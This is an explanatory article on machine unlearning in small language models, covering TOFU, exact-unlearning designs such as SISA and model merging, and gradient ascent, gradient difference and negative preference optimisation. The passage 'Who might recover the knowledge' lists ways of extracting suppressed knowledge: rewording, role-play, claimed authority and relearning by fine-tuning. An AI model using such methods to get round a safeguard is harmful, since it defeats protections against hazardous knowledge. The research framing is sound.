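# Whether fine-tuned small language models can forget learned knowledge without losing general competence

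## What it means for a fine-tuned model to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Much of the research uses small language models (roughly 0.1 to 9 billion parameters) because a university group can afford to train one many times. In a typical experiment, researchers teach the model some new facts, then train it again to stop giving a chosen subset of them. The hard part is finding out whether the model has lost those facts and what else it has lost.

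### How facts get into a model

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" has 0.33, and "of" has very little. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", the word "Charles" is a probable continuation because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

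The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on the input text and on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the values passing through the network, and people commonly call the whole set "the weights". A model such as Llama-3.2-1B has about a billion parameters. The ones used to produce "Charles" are also used for grammar, arithmetic and other authors, so there is no separate entry for Darwin to delete, and removing one fact tends to disturb related knowledge.

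Training sets a model's weights by running it on real text and measuring its error, or loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Each training step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining does this on general text, often trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning repeats the process on the pretrained model with a much smaller, chosen dataset. Many unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning in which the loss falls as the taught answer becomes less likely.

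Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, a method popular for small models that trains far fewer weights. It freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds 4.2 million weights; at rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices), A and B together hold about 33,000. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Hu and colleagues trained only 0.3 million weights with RoBERTa-base, a text model of 125 million weights, and reached an average of 87.2 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

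After training, a developer can add BA into W to get an ordinary model with no extra parts. A developer who has kept the adapter can later subtract BA, which perfectly removes everything the adapter taught and takes almost no computation. This does not help when the aim is to forget only part of what the adapter taught, such as two authors out of 200.

### The design of TOFU

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Since the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The smallest task is to forget two of the 200.

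In a trial run, Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a loose instruction to invent 50 authors. It gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often used "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. The researchers then fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from real books.

They fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, computing the loss only on the answers. Five passes through the data at 32 pairs per update took about 625 updates, which is very little training. They scored the result with ROUGE, here the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, went from 0.44 to 0.87, and Llama-2-7B from 0.36 to 0.98. The starting scores look high for models that cannot know anything about these people, presumably because an answer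 repeats so much of its question. "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance" is wrong (she writes historical fiction), yet nearly every word matches a correct answer.

Each unlearning task then divides the 4,000 pairs into two sets. The forget set contains the examples whose influence the model must lose. It makes up 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, which means 2, 10 or 20 authors and 40, 200 or 400 pairs. The remaining 3,960, 3,800 or 3,600 pairs form the retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. Maini and colleagues also test the model on real authors and general world facts to see how far any damage spreads beyond the invented authors.

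Maini and colleagues judge unlearning against a retain-only model, made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on the retain set alone. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines unlearning relative to such a reference. If p* stands for the output probabilities of a model trained without the forget set, unlearning is the search for a model whose probabilities p make the distance D(p, p*) as small as possible. With TOFU, training the reference model takes a few hundred updates, but for facts from pretraining it would take a new pretraining run. TOFU is meant to test methods for cases where retraining is impractical, so Maini and colleagues allow only an amount of work proportional to the size of the forget set, which rules out starting over. They report two scores, Forget Quality for closeness to the retain-only model on the forget set and Model Utility for performance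 on the rest.

For example, one question in the 1% forget set asks what the parents of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti did for a living. Before unlearning, the model should answer that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Afterwards it might say "I'm not sure", one of about a hundred stock replies that Maini and colleagues use in one of their methods, or it might make up an answer. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran the same design on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and one unlearned model answered that the father was an architect and the mother a journalist.

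An invented answer may be closer than "I don't know" to what a model that never learned the facts would produce. The retain-only model was trained on thousands of confident answers about authors, so it will most likely invent one when asked about an unfamiliar name. If a model answers "I don't know" only for two particular names, that pattern shows it was trained to. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model has retained the fact, either. Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the surname. Telling a good guess from a retained fact requires a comparison with the retain-only model.

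TOFU is also simpler than real cases. Each fact concerns one person and is taught in a single wording, and the researchers know exactly which examples taught it. Gupta and colleagues point out that the information in real removal requests may be redundant and hard to separate from its context.

### Suppression, removal and accidental loss

A model can stop giving an answer because the knowledge has been suppressed or because it has been removed. Suppressed knowledge can still be recovered from the model, while removed knowledge is no easier to recover than it would be from a model that never learned it. The usual test can't distinguish the two because it uses only clean queries, which are plain questions about the forget set that don't try to trick the model. If an answer such as the florist and the game developer comes back when someone rewords the question, researchers call it under-forgetting.

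Ren and colleagues instead sort methods by whether they aim to remove the knowledge or only to keep it out of the output. That helps in choosing a method, but what the method achieved has to be judged from its results. Ren and colleagues themselves report growing evidence that methods built for removal behave like suppression.

How much the difference between removal and suppression matters depends on the purpose, and the literature does not quite agree on when suppression is enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough to filter harmful knowledge. The argument for unlearning dangerous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) implies that harmful knowledge needs removal too. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers already get around the refusals. Unlearning would leave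 the model with nothing useful to give even after an attacker had got past them. By that reasoning, suppression is another safeguard of a kind that people know how to bypass, although a stronger one may still be worth having.

The accidental loss of old skills is different from both of these. When a network trains on new material, the updates can overwrite weights that older abilities depended on. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989 as catastrophic interference; machine-learning researchers mostly call it catastrophic forgetting. Nobody chooses a forget set for this kind of loss. It can happen while a developer is teaching the model about 200 authors, and again while the developer is making it forget two of them. In that second stage, losing knowledge that should have stayed is called over-forgetting. Maini and colleagues remark that unlearning invented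 biographies can lead a model to get questions about Barack Obama wrong. A drop in correct answers on the forget set is therefore weak evidence on its own, since a model with badly damaged weights would show it too.

### Who might recover the knowledge

Whether a fact counts as recoverable depends on who is trying and on what they can reach.

The user with the least access can only ask the model questions, through a website or a programming interface. Such a user can still reword or translate a question, set up a role-play or claim special authority. Gupta and colleagues test this kind of access with eight families of prompts and a second language model that keeps revising the attempts that fail.

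Someone who has the weights can also read the network's internal activity while it processes a question, or train the model further. Relearning tests imitate this further training by briefly training an unlearned model and checking whether the forgotten knowledge returns. Access to the weights is normal for small models, since developers publish those of Llama-3.2-3B and many others for anyone to download. Li and colleagues mainly had in mind a company that keeps the weights private and makes the model unlearn dangerous knowledge before offering it to the public. A method that works well enough for that company might be of little use for a model that anyone can download.

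Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. Suppose a firm downloads an unlearned model, unaware that a forget set ever existed, and fine-tunes it to sort customer emails. If this ordinary training brings the forgotten facts back, the unlearning has failed, perhaps without anyone noticing. This case should be treated separately because the usual defence of a weak safeguard, that only a determined expert could get past it, does not apply.

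### Where the idea came from

Unlearning began with data-protection law. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation later gave people a wider right to have their data erased. Neither the ruling nor Article 17 mentions the weights of a trained model, but Ren and colleagues read data-protection law as implying a need for some way to erase data from them.

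The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which aimed to make systems run as if the deleted data had never existed. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depended on its data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, they subtracted its terms from the sums and recomputed the model. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Because the result matched a retrained model, forgetting had no side effects. This method doesn't work for language models because each training update starts from weights that all the earlier examples have already changed, so one example's contribution is not stored in a separate term that can be subtracted. Most unlearning methods for language models are therefore approximate and can have side effects.

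In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) were among the first to try unlearning on language models. They used small versions of GPT-Neo, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and reversed the direction of training on 200-token passages that the models had memorised. They counted a passage as forgotten once a model reproduced it no more readily than text it had never seen. This is a sensible standard for recitation, but a model that can't recite a biography may still be able to answer questions about it.

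The safety use dates from 2024, when Li and colleagues released WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. It borrows its vocabulary from privacy work but applies it under different conditions. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, which covers Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, the forget set is papers and documents on the hazardous subjects, and the retain set is text from Wikipedia. The models learned the hazardous material in pretraining, from sources that nobody has listed in full, and training a retain-only model for comparison would take a lot of compute.

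The question of whether a small model can forget without losing general competence contains two questions. The first, about behaviour, is whether the model stops answering while keeping its other abilities at a level its users can accept. Clean queries on the forget set and ordinary tests on everything else can largely answer this. The second is whether the knowledge is gone. No fixed list of questions can settle that, because a different question or a little more training might still recover the knowledge.

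## Why facts taught in fine-tuning differ from facts learned in pretraining

If a model learned a fact only in fine-tuning, its developer can remove the fact by going back to the weights saved before fine-tuning and fine-tuning again without the forget set. This requires no special method and produces the retain-only model itself. There is no equally easy way to remove a fact learned in pretraining.

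### Repeating the fine-tuning

The saved weights were never trained on the forget set, and the new training leaves it out, so it cannot have influenced the result. The developer needs the saved copy because, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), there is no efficient way to work backwards from the final weights.

For a small model, the new run takes little compute. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with low-rank adapters in four stages, which covered following instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. On four H100s, a common data-centre chip for AI, all four stages took about 2 hours for a model of 1 billion parameters and 12 hours for one of 8 billion. TOFU made up about a fifth of the examples processed. Despite these short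 run times, one reason to use an approximate method on a small fine-tuned model outside a benchmark is that a new run fails in some ordinary situations.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, note that exact unlearning requires the original fine-tuning data, and someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often has only the weights. The developer also has to repeat any later training. For example, if the model learned about the authors first and mathematics afterwards, the mathematics training started from weights already trained on facts about the authors. Similarly, discarding an adapter leaves in place any influence it had on weights trained later while it was attached.

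The fact may also have been in the pretraining data. If a company fine-tunes a model on its files about a well-known politician and then undoes the fine-tuning perfectly, the model may still output the politician's birthplace correctly.

A model that is fine-tuned again from scratch without the forget set can still answer some questions about it correctly. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on retain data alone may teach a model something about a forget set it has never seen. With TOFU, this is presumably because the invented authors are so alike. Such guesses aren't evidence that removal failed, but a person who had asked for erasure might still see the model guess correctly.

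### Splitting the data in advance

One rerun takes little compute, but requests may keep coming. If 500 people contributed data and all of them withdraw it one at a time, rerunning after each request means training on about 250 people's data on average. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the retraining needed for each request. The developer divides the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. Within a shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each slice. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model for its shard, starting from the weights saved just before the example's slice was added.

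Bourtoule and colleagues divided their training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. They could then unlearn data 4.63 times faster than by full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting each model from pretrained weights cut the accuracy loss on hard tasks to about two points, which is encouraging for fine-tuning because it always starts from pretrained weights.

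Results with language models are less encouraging. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (2025) found that SISA lowered accuracy on both the retained and the test data because each model was trained on less data. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that every question also has to go through every model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) judges the approach rarely practical for modern language models because of the storage and special training pipeline it requires.

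Low-rank adapters reduce the storage. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) train the adapter in the network's last layer on slice 1, freeze it, train the adapter one layer earlier on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone withdraws data from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all those trained after it, without retraining. A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so the developer also trains copies with the slices in other orders. With four slices, a copy trained in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 keeps three of its adapters when slice 1 loses an example.

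This layout reduces ability only slightly. With it, Llama-2-7B scored 43.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 43.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scoring 43.0 compared with 46.3. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured how accuracy changes over many deletions only on image classifiers.

Kuo and colleagues use model merging instead. They fine-tune the same pretrained model separately on each person's data, record how each run changed the weights, and combine the changes into one model. To remove a person's data, they repeat that person's run and subtract the resulting weight changes from the merged model. The repeated run must reproduce the original exactly, so it needs the same random seed, software and hardware.

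Merging many models hurts accuracy, and the usual fixes make deletion take a lot of computation. Some methods keep a mask for each person, which selects the weights that matter for that person's data, but they calculate it from the merged model, so deleting one person makes everyone else's mask out of date. SIFT-Masks randomly sets, before any training, whether each weight may only rise or only fall. Each person's mask marks the weights that changed in that person's own training run, so other people's deletions don't affect it. Kuo and colleagues, who developed the method, merged up to 2,500 models, using base models of 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters, and improved accuracy by 5–80% over plain merging.

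Kuo and colleagues' formulas give these worst-case costs for one deletion when 500 people's data remain:

| Approach | People whose data must be retrained on | Storage, in copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on everything left | 500 | 1 |
| SISA with 20 shards | 25 | 20 |
| Plain merging | 1 | 1 |
| SIFT-Masks | 1 | about 17 |

Adapter partition and aggregation, a relative of SISA, saves computation by retraining only the adapters that a deletion affects. However, it groups the data by content, and Kuo and colleagues object that removing one person's data can change the groups, in which case an exact result requires retraining from scratch.

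*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), from Microsoft AI, describes a more recent design that keeps personal data out of the shared weights. It combines a fixed base model, adapters that hold subject skills but no user data, and a small separate module for each user. Deleting a user's module removes that user's data. In tests on Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the outputs after deletion returned close to the baseline, with a divergence of about 0.21 (identical outputs would give zero) and 82–89% of checks passed. The guarantee of removal therefore comes from the design, and the measurements only roughly confirm it.

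### Comparing the two kinds of fact

None of these designs helps with facts from pretraining. To remove those, a developer has to alter the existing weights, and most methods for doing this have been shown to work on fine-tuned facts. Only experiments can show whether they also work on pretrained ones.

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 28,600 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The benchmark was called DUET in the paper's February version and DUAL in the July conference version. They measured each fact's popularity by counting the Wikipedia pages linked to its subject and its answer. The capital of Poland scores 2,435, and the founder of the juice company Welch's scores 44.

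They then compared Llama-3.1-8B as released with a copy fine-tuned on all 28,600 questions. Both had to forget 482 facts about cities, either the least or the most popular 5%, by three methods: gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forget set; gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set; and negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent. They measured retention as ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score used with TOFU, on 500 other city questions. At one learning rate (the size of each training step), negative preference optimisation gave these scores:

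| Facts to forget | Model | Forget set, before and after | Retained facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | As released | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.87 → 0.79 |
| Rare | Fine-tuned | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| Popular | As released | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.89 |
| Popular | Fine-tuned | 0.94 → 0.36 | 0.99 → 0.85 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the forget data first gives smoother forgetting and 10–50% higher retention, a range they take from plots across learning rates. This range needs some care because the fine-tuned model had also been trained on the retained questions and was already about 14% ahead on them before unlearning began. In the table, the advantage reverses for popular facts, but there the released model kept its other knowledge without forgetting any of the facts it was meant to forget.

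The rise from 0.77 to 0.92 is strange because the training was meant to lower that score. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning signal works like further training on familiar facts. But when another language model graded the answers, accuracy on the popular forget set fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so the apparent improvement may be largely a matter of wording. The pattern also varies between models. At the same learning rate, a fine-tuned Gemma-7B hardly forgot popular facts under two of the three methods. General ability was steadier, with scores on MMLU and a common-sense test changing by at most 3%.

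A larger limit of this experiment is that Borisiuk and colleagues kept only questions that the released Llama model could already answer. Their fine-tuning therefore rehearsed facts from pretraining instead of teaching new ones. The experiment shows how rehearsal affects forgetting, but not whether newly taught facts are easier to remove.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It compares real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones, in two models that take images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models knew the real items from pretraining and learned the invented ones through low-rank adapters. Under negative preference optimisation with identical settings, performance on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined slowly.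 The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some removed almost no knowledge and others badly damaged the model.

Using identical settings may not make the comparison fair. Chew and colleagues show elsewhere in the same paper that changing a shared learning rate can reverse which of two methods looks better, and a setting that suits facts taught in fine-tuning may be too weak for facts learned in pretraining. Still, we would expect the difference in speed if fine-tuning makes a small, recent change to the weights that further training can easily undo.

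They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose that forgetting a pretrained fact means lowering the model's score on it by γ, and that moving the weights by one unit of distance lowers the score by at most K. The weights must then move at least γ/K. Suppose further that moving them a distance d costs other knowledge at least μd²/2, minus a possible gain of at most ε₀d, where μ measures how sharply the damage grows and ε₀ how much room for improvement there was. Substituting the minimum distance gives a loss of at least

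μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K,

which is above zero when ε₀ is small enough. For a fine-tuned fact, the developer can return to the earlier weights and lose nothing.

Both halves are weaker than they look. Chew and colleagues derive the loss for pretrained facts by assuming that every substantial change to the weights damages other knowledge. They call this assumption strong themselves, and it is close to assuming the conclusion. The loss for fine-tuned facts is zero because they measure it against the weights from before fine-tuning. In a TOFU experiment, returning to those weights would erase what the model learned about all 200 authors, including the 198 it should remember.

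The evidence gives some reason to doubt benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts. These include TOFU and six of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list. *PULSE* (2025) had already warned that fine-tuned and pretrained facts might differ in how hard they are to remove. When Chew and colleagues tested nine methods on real-world knowledge, none removed the targets while preserving the rest. Gradient difference, the best method on LLaVA, cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images of the targets from 75% to 4%, but also cut accuracy on items the model was meant to retain from 72% to 48%.

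Ren and colleagues identify another way that testing on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is. These facts are prone to catastrophic forgetting, so some of the drop in performance on the forget set may be damage that almost any further training would have caused. A high forgetting score on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on facts learned in pretraining.

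### Wording and passages

Fine-tuned facts also differ from one another, depending on how the training text presented them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught Gemma2-2B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B the same invented facts in different forms. The facts came from two datasets, one with 862 facts about 100 people and the other an extended version of TOFU. They then unlearned some of the facts at increasing strength and gave each run a single score. A score of 0.5 means that target and retained facts disappeared at the same rate, and higher scores mean more selective forgetting.

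Teaching each fact in several wordings helped models forget it. When Wu and colleagues tested the models with unseen phrasings, using several wordings did as well as or better than using one in 44 of 48 comparisons (two scores for each of 24 set-ups), though many of the gains were small. With Gemma2-2B and gradient ascent on the original training texts, one score rose from 0.52 to 0.60. This is surprising because the paraphrases had also made the models better at recalling the facts in new phrasings, and one might have expected better-learned facts to be harder to remove.

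Putting several facts in one passage had the opposite effect. When a short biography gave a man's birthplace, job and children, and the task was to forget only some of these facts, most scores were close to 0.5, meaning the models forgot his other details about as fast as the targeted ones. Scores improved when Wu and colleagues made the models forget everything about chosen people. They also improved by 0.09 to 0.14 when the passages listed the facts in separate sentences.

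This may be part of why pretrained facts are difficult to delete, since much pretraining text mixes many facts in one passage. Wu and colleagues didn't test pretraining and leave the question open. Developers preparing fine-tuning data would do well to write each fact that someone may later want deleted in its own sentence, and in several wordings.

### The order of training

The order in which a model learned things also affects how it forgets. Yu and colleagues use this to argue against retrain equivalence, the standard that an unlearned model should match the retain-only model. Their argument concerns local methods, which use only the forget set and no information about the model's history. Two models that learned the same material in different orders have slightly different weights, and the same unlearning procedure may enlarge the difference until they can't both match one retrained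 model.

Yu and colleagues prove this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, under gradient ascent, where each step multiplies the relevant part of the difference by a factor greater than one. If the factor is 1.2, a difference of 0.1 grows to about 3.8 after 20 steps.

One could object that each model should be compared with its own retrained reference, trained in the same order. The theorem's result also depends partly on gradient ascent, which in linear regression pushes predictions on the forget set ever further from the correct values. If gradient ascent runs long enough, it moves almost any model away from any fixed target, whatever the training order. The experiments are therefore better evidence, because they cover only the first few steps.

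Yu and colleagues moved the refusal stage to each of the four positions in the training sequence and then unlearned the refusals. Models from the same starting point diverged within a few updates. For the largest models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. With Llama-3.2-1B and gradient ascent, the log-probability of refusing fell by 0.18 when the refusals had come last and by 5.3 to 7.9 when they had come earlier.

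These results complicate the suspicion that benchmarks like TOFU are too easy. A TOFU model unlearns facts about fictitious authors right after learning them, and the results suggest that unlearning is slowest with this timing, at least for refusals. A new fact may therefore be easier to forget than one from pretraining, and easier still if the model has had other training since learning it.

The order in which a model learns responses can also affect how thoroughly it forgets them. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded openings that agreed to help. They taught the responses in all six possible orders, then applied gradient ascent to one of the two agreeing versions. In the two orders that began with the targeted wording, the forgetting was deep, meaning that both agreeing versions became less likely than the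 refusal. In the other four it was superficial, and only the targeted wording became unlikely. This difference was clear after ten passes through the data.

The experiment is small and concerns phrasing more than facts. If the pattern holds for facts, a local method could pass a test on one model but forget too little on another that had learned the same data in a different order. An outside developer who downloads a model often can't find out that order. Yu and colleagues' argument doesn't extend to methods that also train on the retain set, or to designs such as SISA that prepare for deletion in advance. A developer who repeats the original fine-tuning in its original order also avoids the problem.

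## How the main unlearning methods change a model

Most unlearning methods take a trained model and run a short further training on it, using a forget set and usually a retain set. The training minimises

forget loss + λ × retain loss,

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mostly in the forget loss, which shapes both what the model says when someone asks about the forgotten material and how much else changes. They all take the forget set as given, but outside a benchmark somebody has to build it.

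### Choosing the forget set

In TOFU, everything the model knows about an author comes from 20 known question-answer pairs. A real request is more likely to name a song, a person or a subject, and the developer then has to find the training text behind it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) calls this step forget-set curation and offers a benchmark for it, CleanSlate, with 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. Each request requires a model to stop reciting certain works word for word while keeping its knowledge about them.

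The text of a single song can be scattered across many documents. In one training corpus, matching runs of five words cover 94.2% of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the matches come from at least 147 documents. Its lyrics also appear in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Some of the matching text may be older than the song. About a fifth of the lyrics of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appear in a corpus that predates the song, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

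Jha and colleagues built forget sets for 50 works at a time in three ways: by searching for keywords, by searching for exactly matching text, and by using the passages on which they would later test the model. They ran three unlearning methods on each forget set. SimNPO lowers the probability of the target text, RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on that text, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the target words. A passage counted as recitable if the model gave the correct next 100 characters a probability of at least 0.001. The table gives the percentage fall in recitable passages, first for the works to be forgotten and then for works the model should have kept, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B.

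| How they built the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Exact-match search | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| The test passages themselves | 100 / 84.9 | 100 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

The same keyword-search forget sets produced weak forgetting with SimNPO and nearly complete forgetting with UNDIAL, so a forgetting score depends on both the forget set and the method. No combination limited forgetting to the requested works. Llama-3.1-8B did especially badly with keyword search and SimNPO, losing 28.9% of the passages it could recite from the requested works and 51.2% of those from the others. Even when unlearning used the test passages themselves, which no real developer would have, the models also stopped reciting most of the other works. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of language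 that songs and books share.

The comparison between forget sets is less precise than the comparison between methods. The searches returned different amounts of text, and because the number of passes through the data was fixed, more text meant more updates. The searched corpora are the Olmo models' training data and only stand in for the unpublished training data of Llama and Qwen. This mismatch can't fully explain the weak results, because Olmo-3-7B itself lost only 1.0% of the requested passages with keyword search and SimNPO. Searching is probably harder for facts than for lyrics, because a fact can appear in any wording.

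### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign of the weight updates reversed, and it needs only the forget set. For each question and answer, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to increase the loss. Learning the answer lowered the loss, so raising it again should roughly undo the learning.

This training has no natural end, because the loss can always go higher, however unlikely the florist and the game developer have become as an answer. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer. It is 13.8 when p is one in a million and 27.6 when p is one in a trillion.

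The updates in gradient ascent also don't shrink as the method succeeds. A model gives each possible next token a raw score before it computes probabilities, and the loss changes with the correct token's score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. Ordinary training raises p toward 1, so the rate approaches zero. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the rate rises from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to 0.99 when p is 0.01, and stays close to 1 from then on. The updates therefore remain nearly at full strength after the model has stopped giving the targeted facts, and they change weights that it also uses for grammar and its other knowledge.

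Gradient ascent can turn a language model's output into repeated words or gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They prove that in logistic regression, a very simple kind of model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point by an amount proportional to the number of steps.

They also followed a Llama-2-7B model through TOFU's smallest task, forgetting two authors. Forget Quality peaked at the sixth update and then dropped sharply. More forgetting can lower this score because it measures closeness to the retain-only model, which still gives the correct answer some probability as a reasonable guess. If unlearning pushes that probability far lower, the model is easy to tell apart from one that never learned the fact. Developers may not be able to tell when to stop, since Zhang and colleagues found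 no pattern in when the peak comes, and outside a benchmark there may be no retain-only model to compare against.

### Gradient difference

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, so the updates raise the loss on the two authors to forget and lower it on the other 198. A common variant, which Maini and colleagues call KL minimisation, instead penalises any change in the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set. It needs a copy of the original model for comparison. Maini and colleagues describe their versions of all these methods as weak and offer them as a baseline for others to beat.

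The retain term slows the damage but doesn't remove its cause, which is that the forget loss has no limit. With λ = 1, the total improves whenever the loss on the forget set rises faster than the loss on the retain set, so training can keep reducing the model's ability as it forgets more. The retain term also protects only what the retain set covers. In Zhang and colleagues' two-author test, gradient ascent with a retain term peaked at the sixth update and then declined, just as it did without one.

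The two parts of the loss can also push the same weights in opposite directions, in which case the weights move in the direction of the larger gradient. Ren and colleagues describe scaling the two gradients to equal length before combining them, so that each update makes progress on both aims.

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tried changing less of the network. Their entry in an unlearning competition used OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, which the organisers had fine-tuned on documents and invented personal details. To find where the model retrieves such details, they added noise to a person's name at the input, which made the model answer wrongly, then restored the original internal values one point at a time. Restoring them in the first six layers brought back the correct answer.

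They then trained only those six layers, and steeply raised the weight on the retain loss whenever that loss grew. When all the layers were trained for eight passes, the 7-billion-parameter model answered none of the forget set correctly, but only 34% of the retain set. Training the first six layers gave a much better balance, with 15% correct on the forget set and 95% on the retain set. Knowledge outside the retain set was much less well protected, and the 7-billion-parameter version they finally submitted fell almost to the level of guessing on MMLU.

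### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a lower bound on the forget loss. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation, a common method for training chatbots to favour the answer people preferred over the one they rejected. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected answer and uses no preferred answer.

Let r be the model's current probability for an answer divided by the probability that the original model gave it. At the start r is 1, and it shrinks as the model forgets. The loss for one answer is

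(2/b) × ln(1 + r^b),

where b is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r approaches zero, so does the loss, which can go no lower.

The gradient shows what this does to training. The gradient of ln(1 + r^b) is b × r^b/(1 + r^b) times the gradient of ln r. Multiplying by 2/b leaves 2r^b/(1 + r^b). The original model's probability never changes, so the gradient of ln r equals the gradient of the log of the current probability, and that is exactly the gradient that gradient ascent uses. The NPO gradient is therefore the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

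w = 2r^b/(1 + r^b).

Here is how w changes with b = 0.1, for an answer 20 tokens long.

| ln r | Average fall in each token's probability | w in gradient ascent | w in NPO | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| −20 | to about a third | 1 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| −50 | to about a twelfth | 1 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

With b = 0.1, for example, at ln r = −20, r^b is e⁻², or 0.135, and w is 0.27/1.135, or about 0.24. By ln r = −50, the answer adds almost nothing to the update. A larger b makes this happen sooner. With b = 1, w is already down to 0.013 at ln r = −5, while a b very close to zero turns NPO back into gradient ascent.

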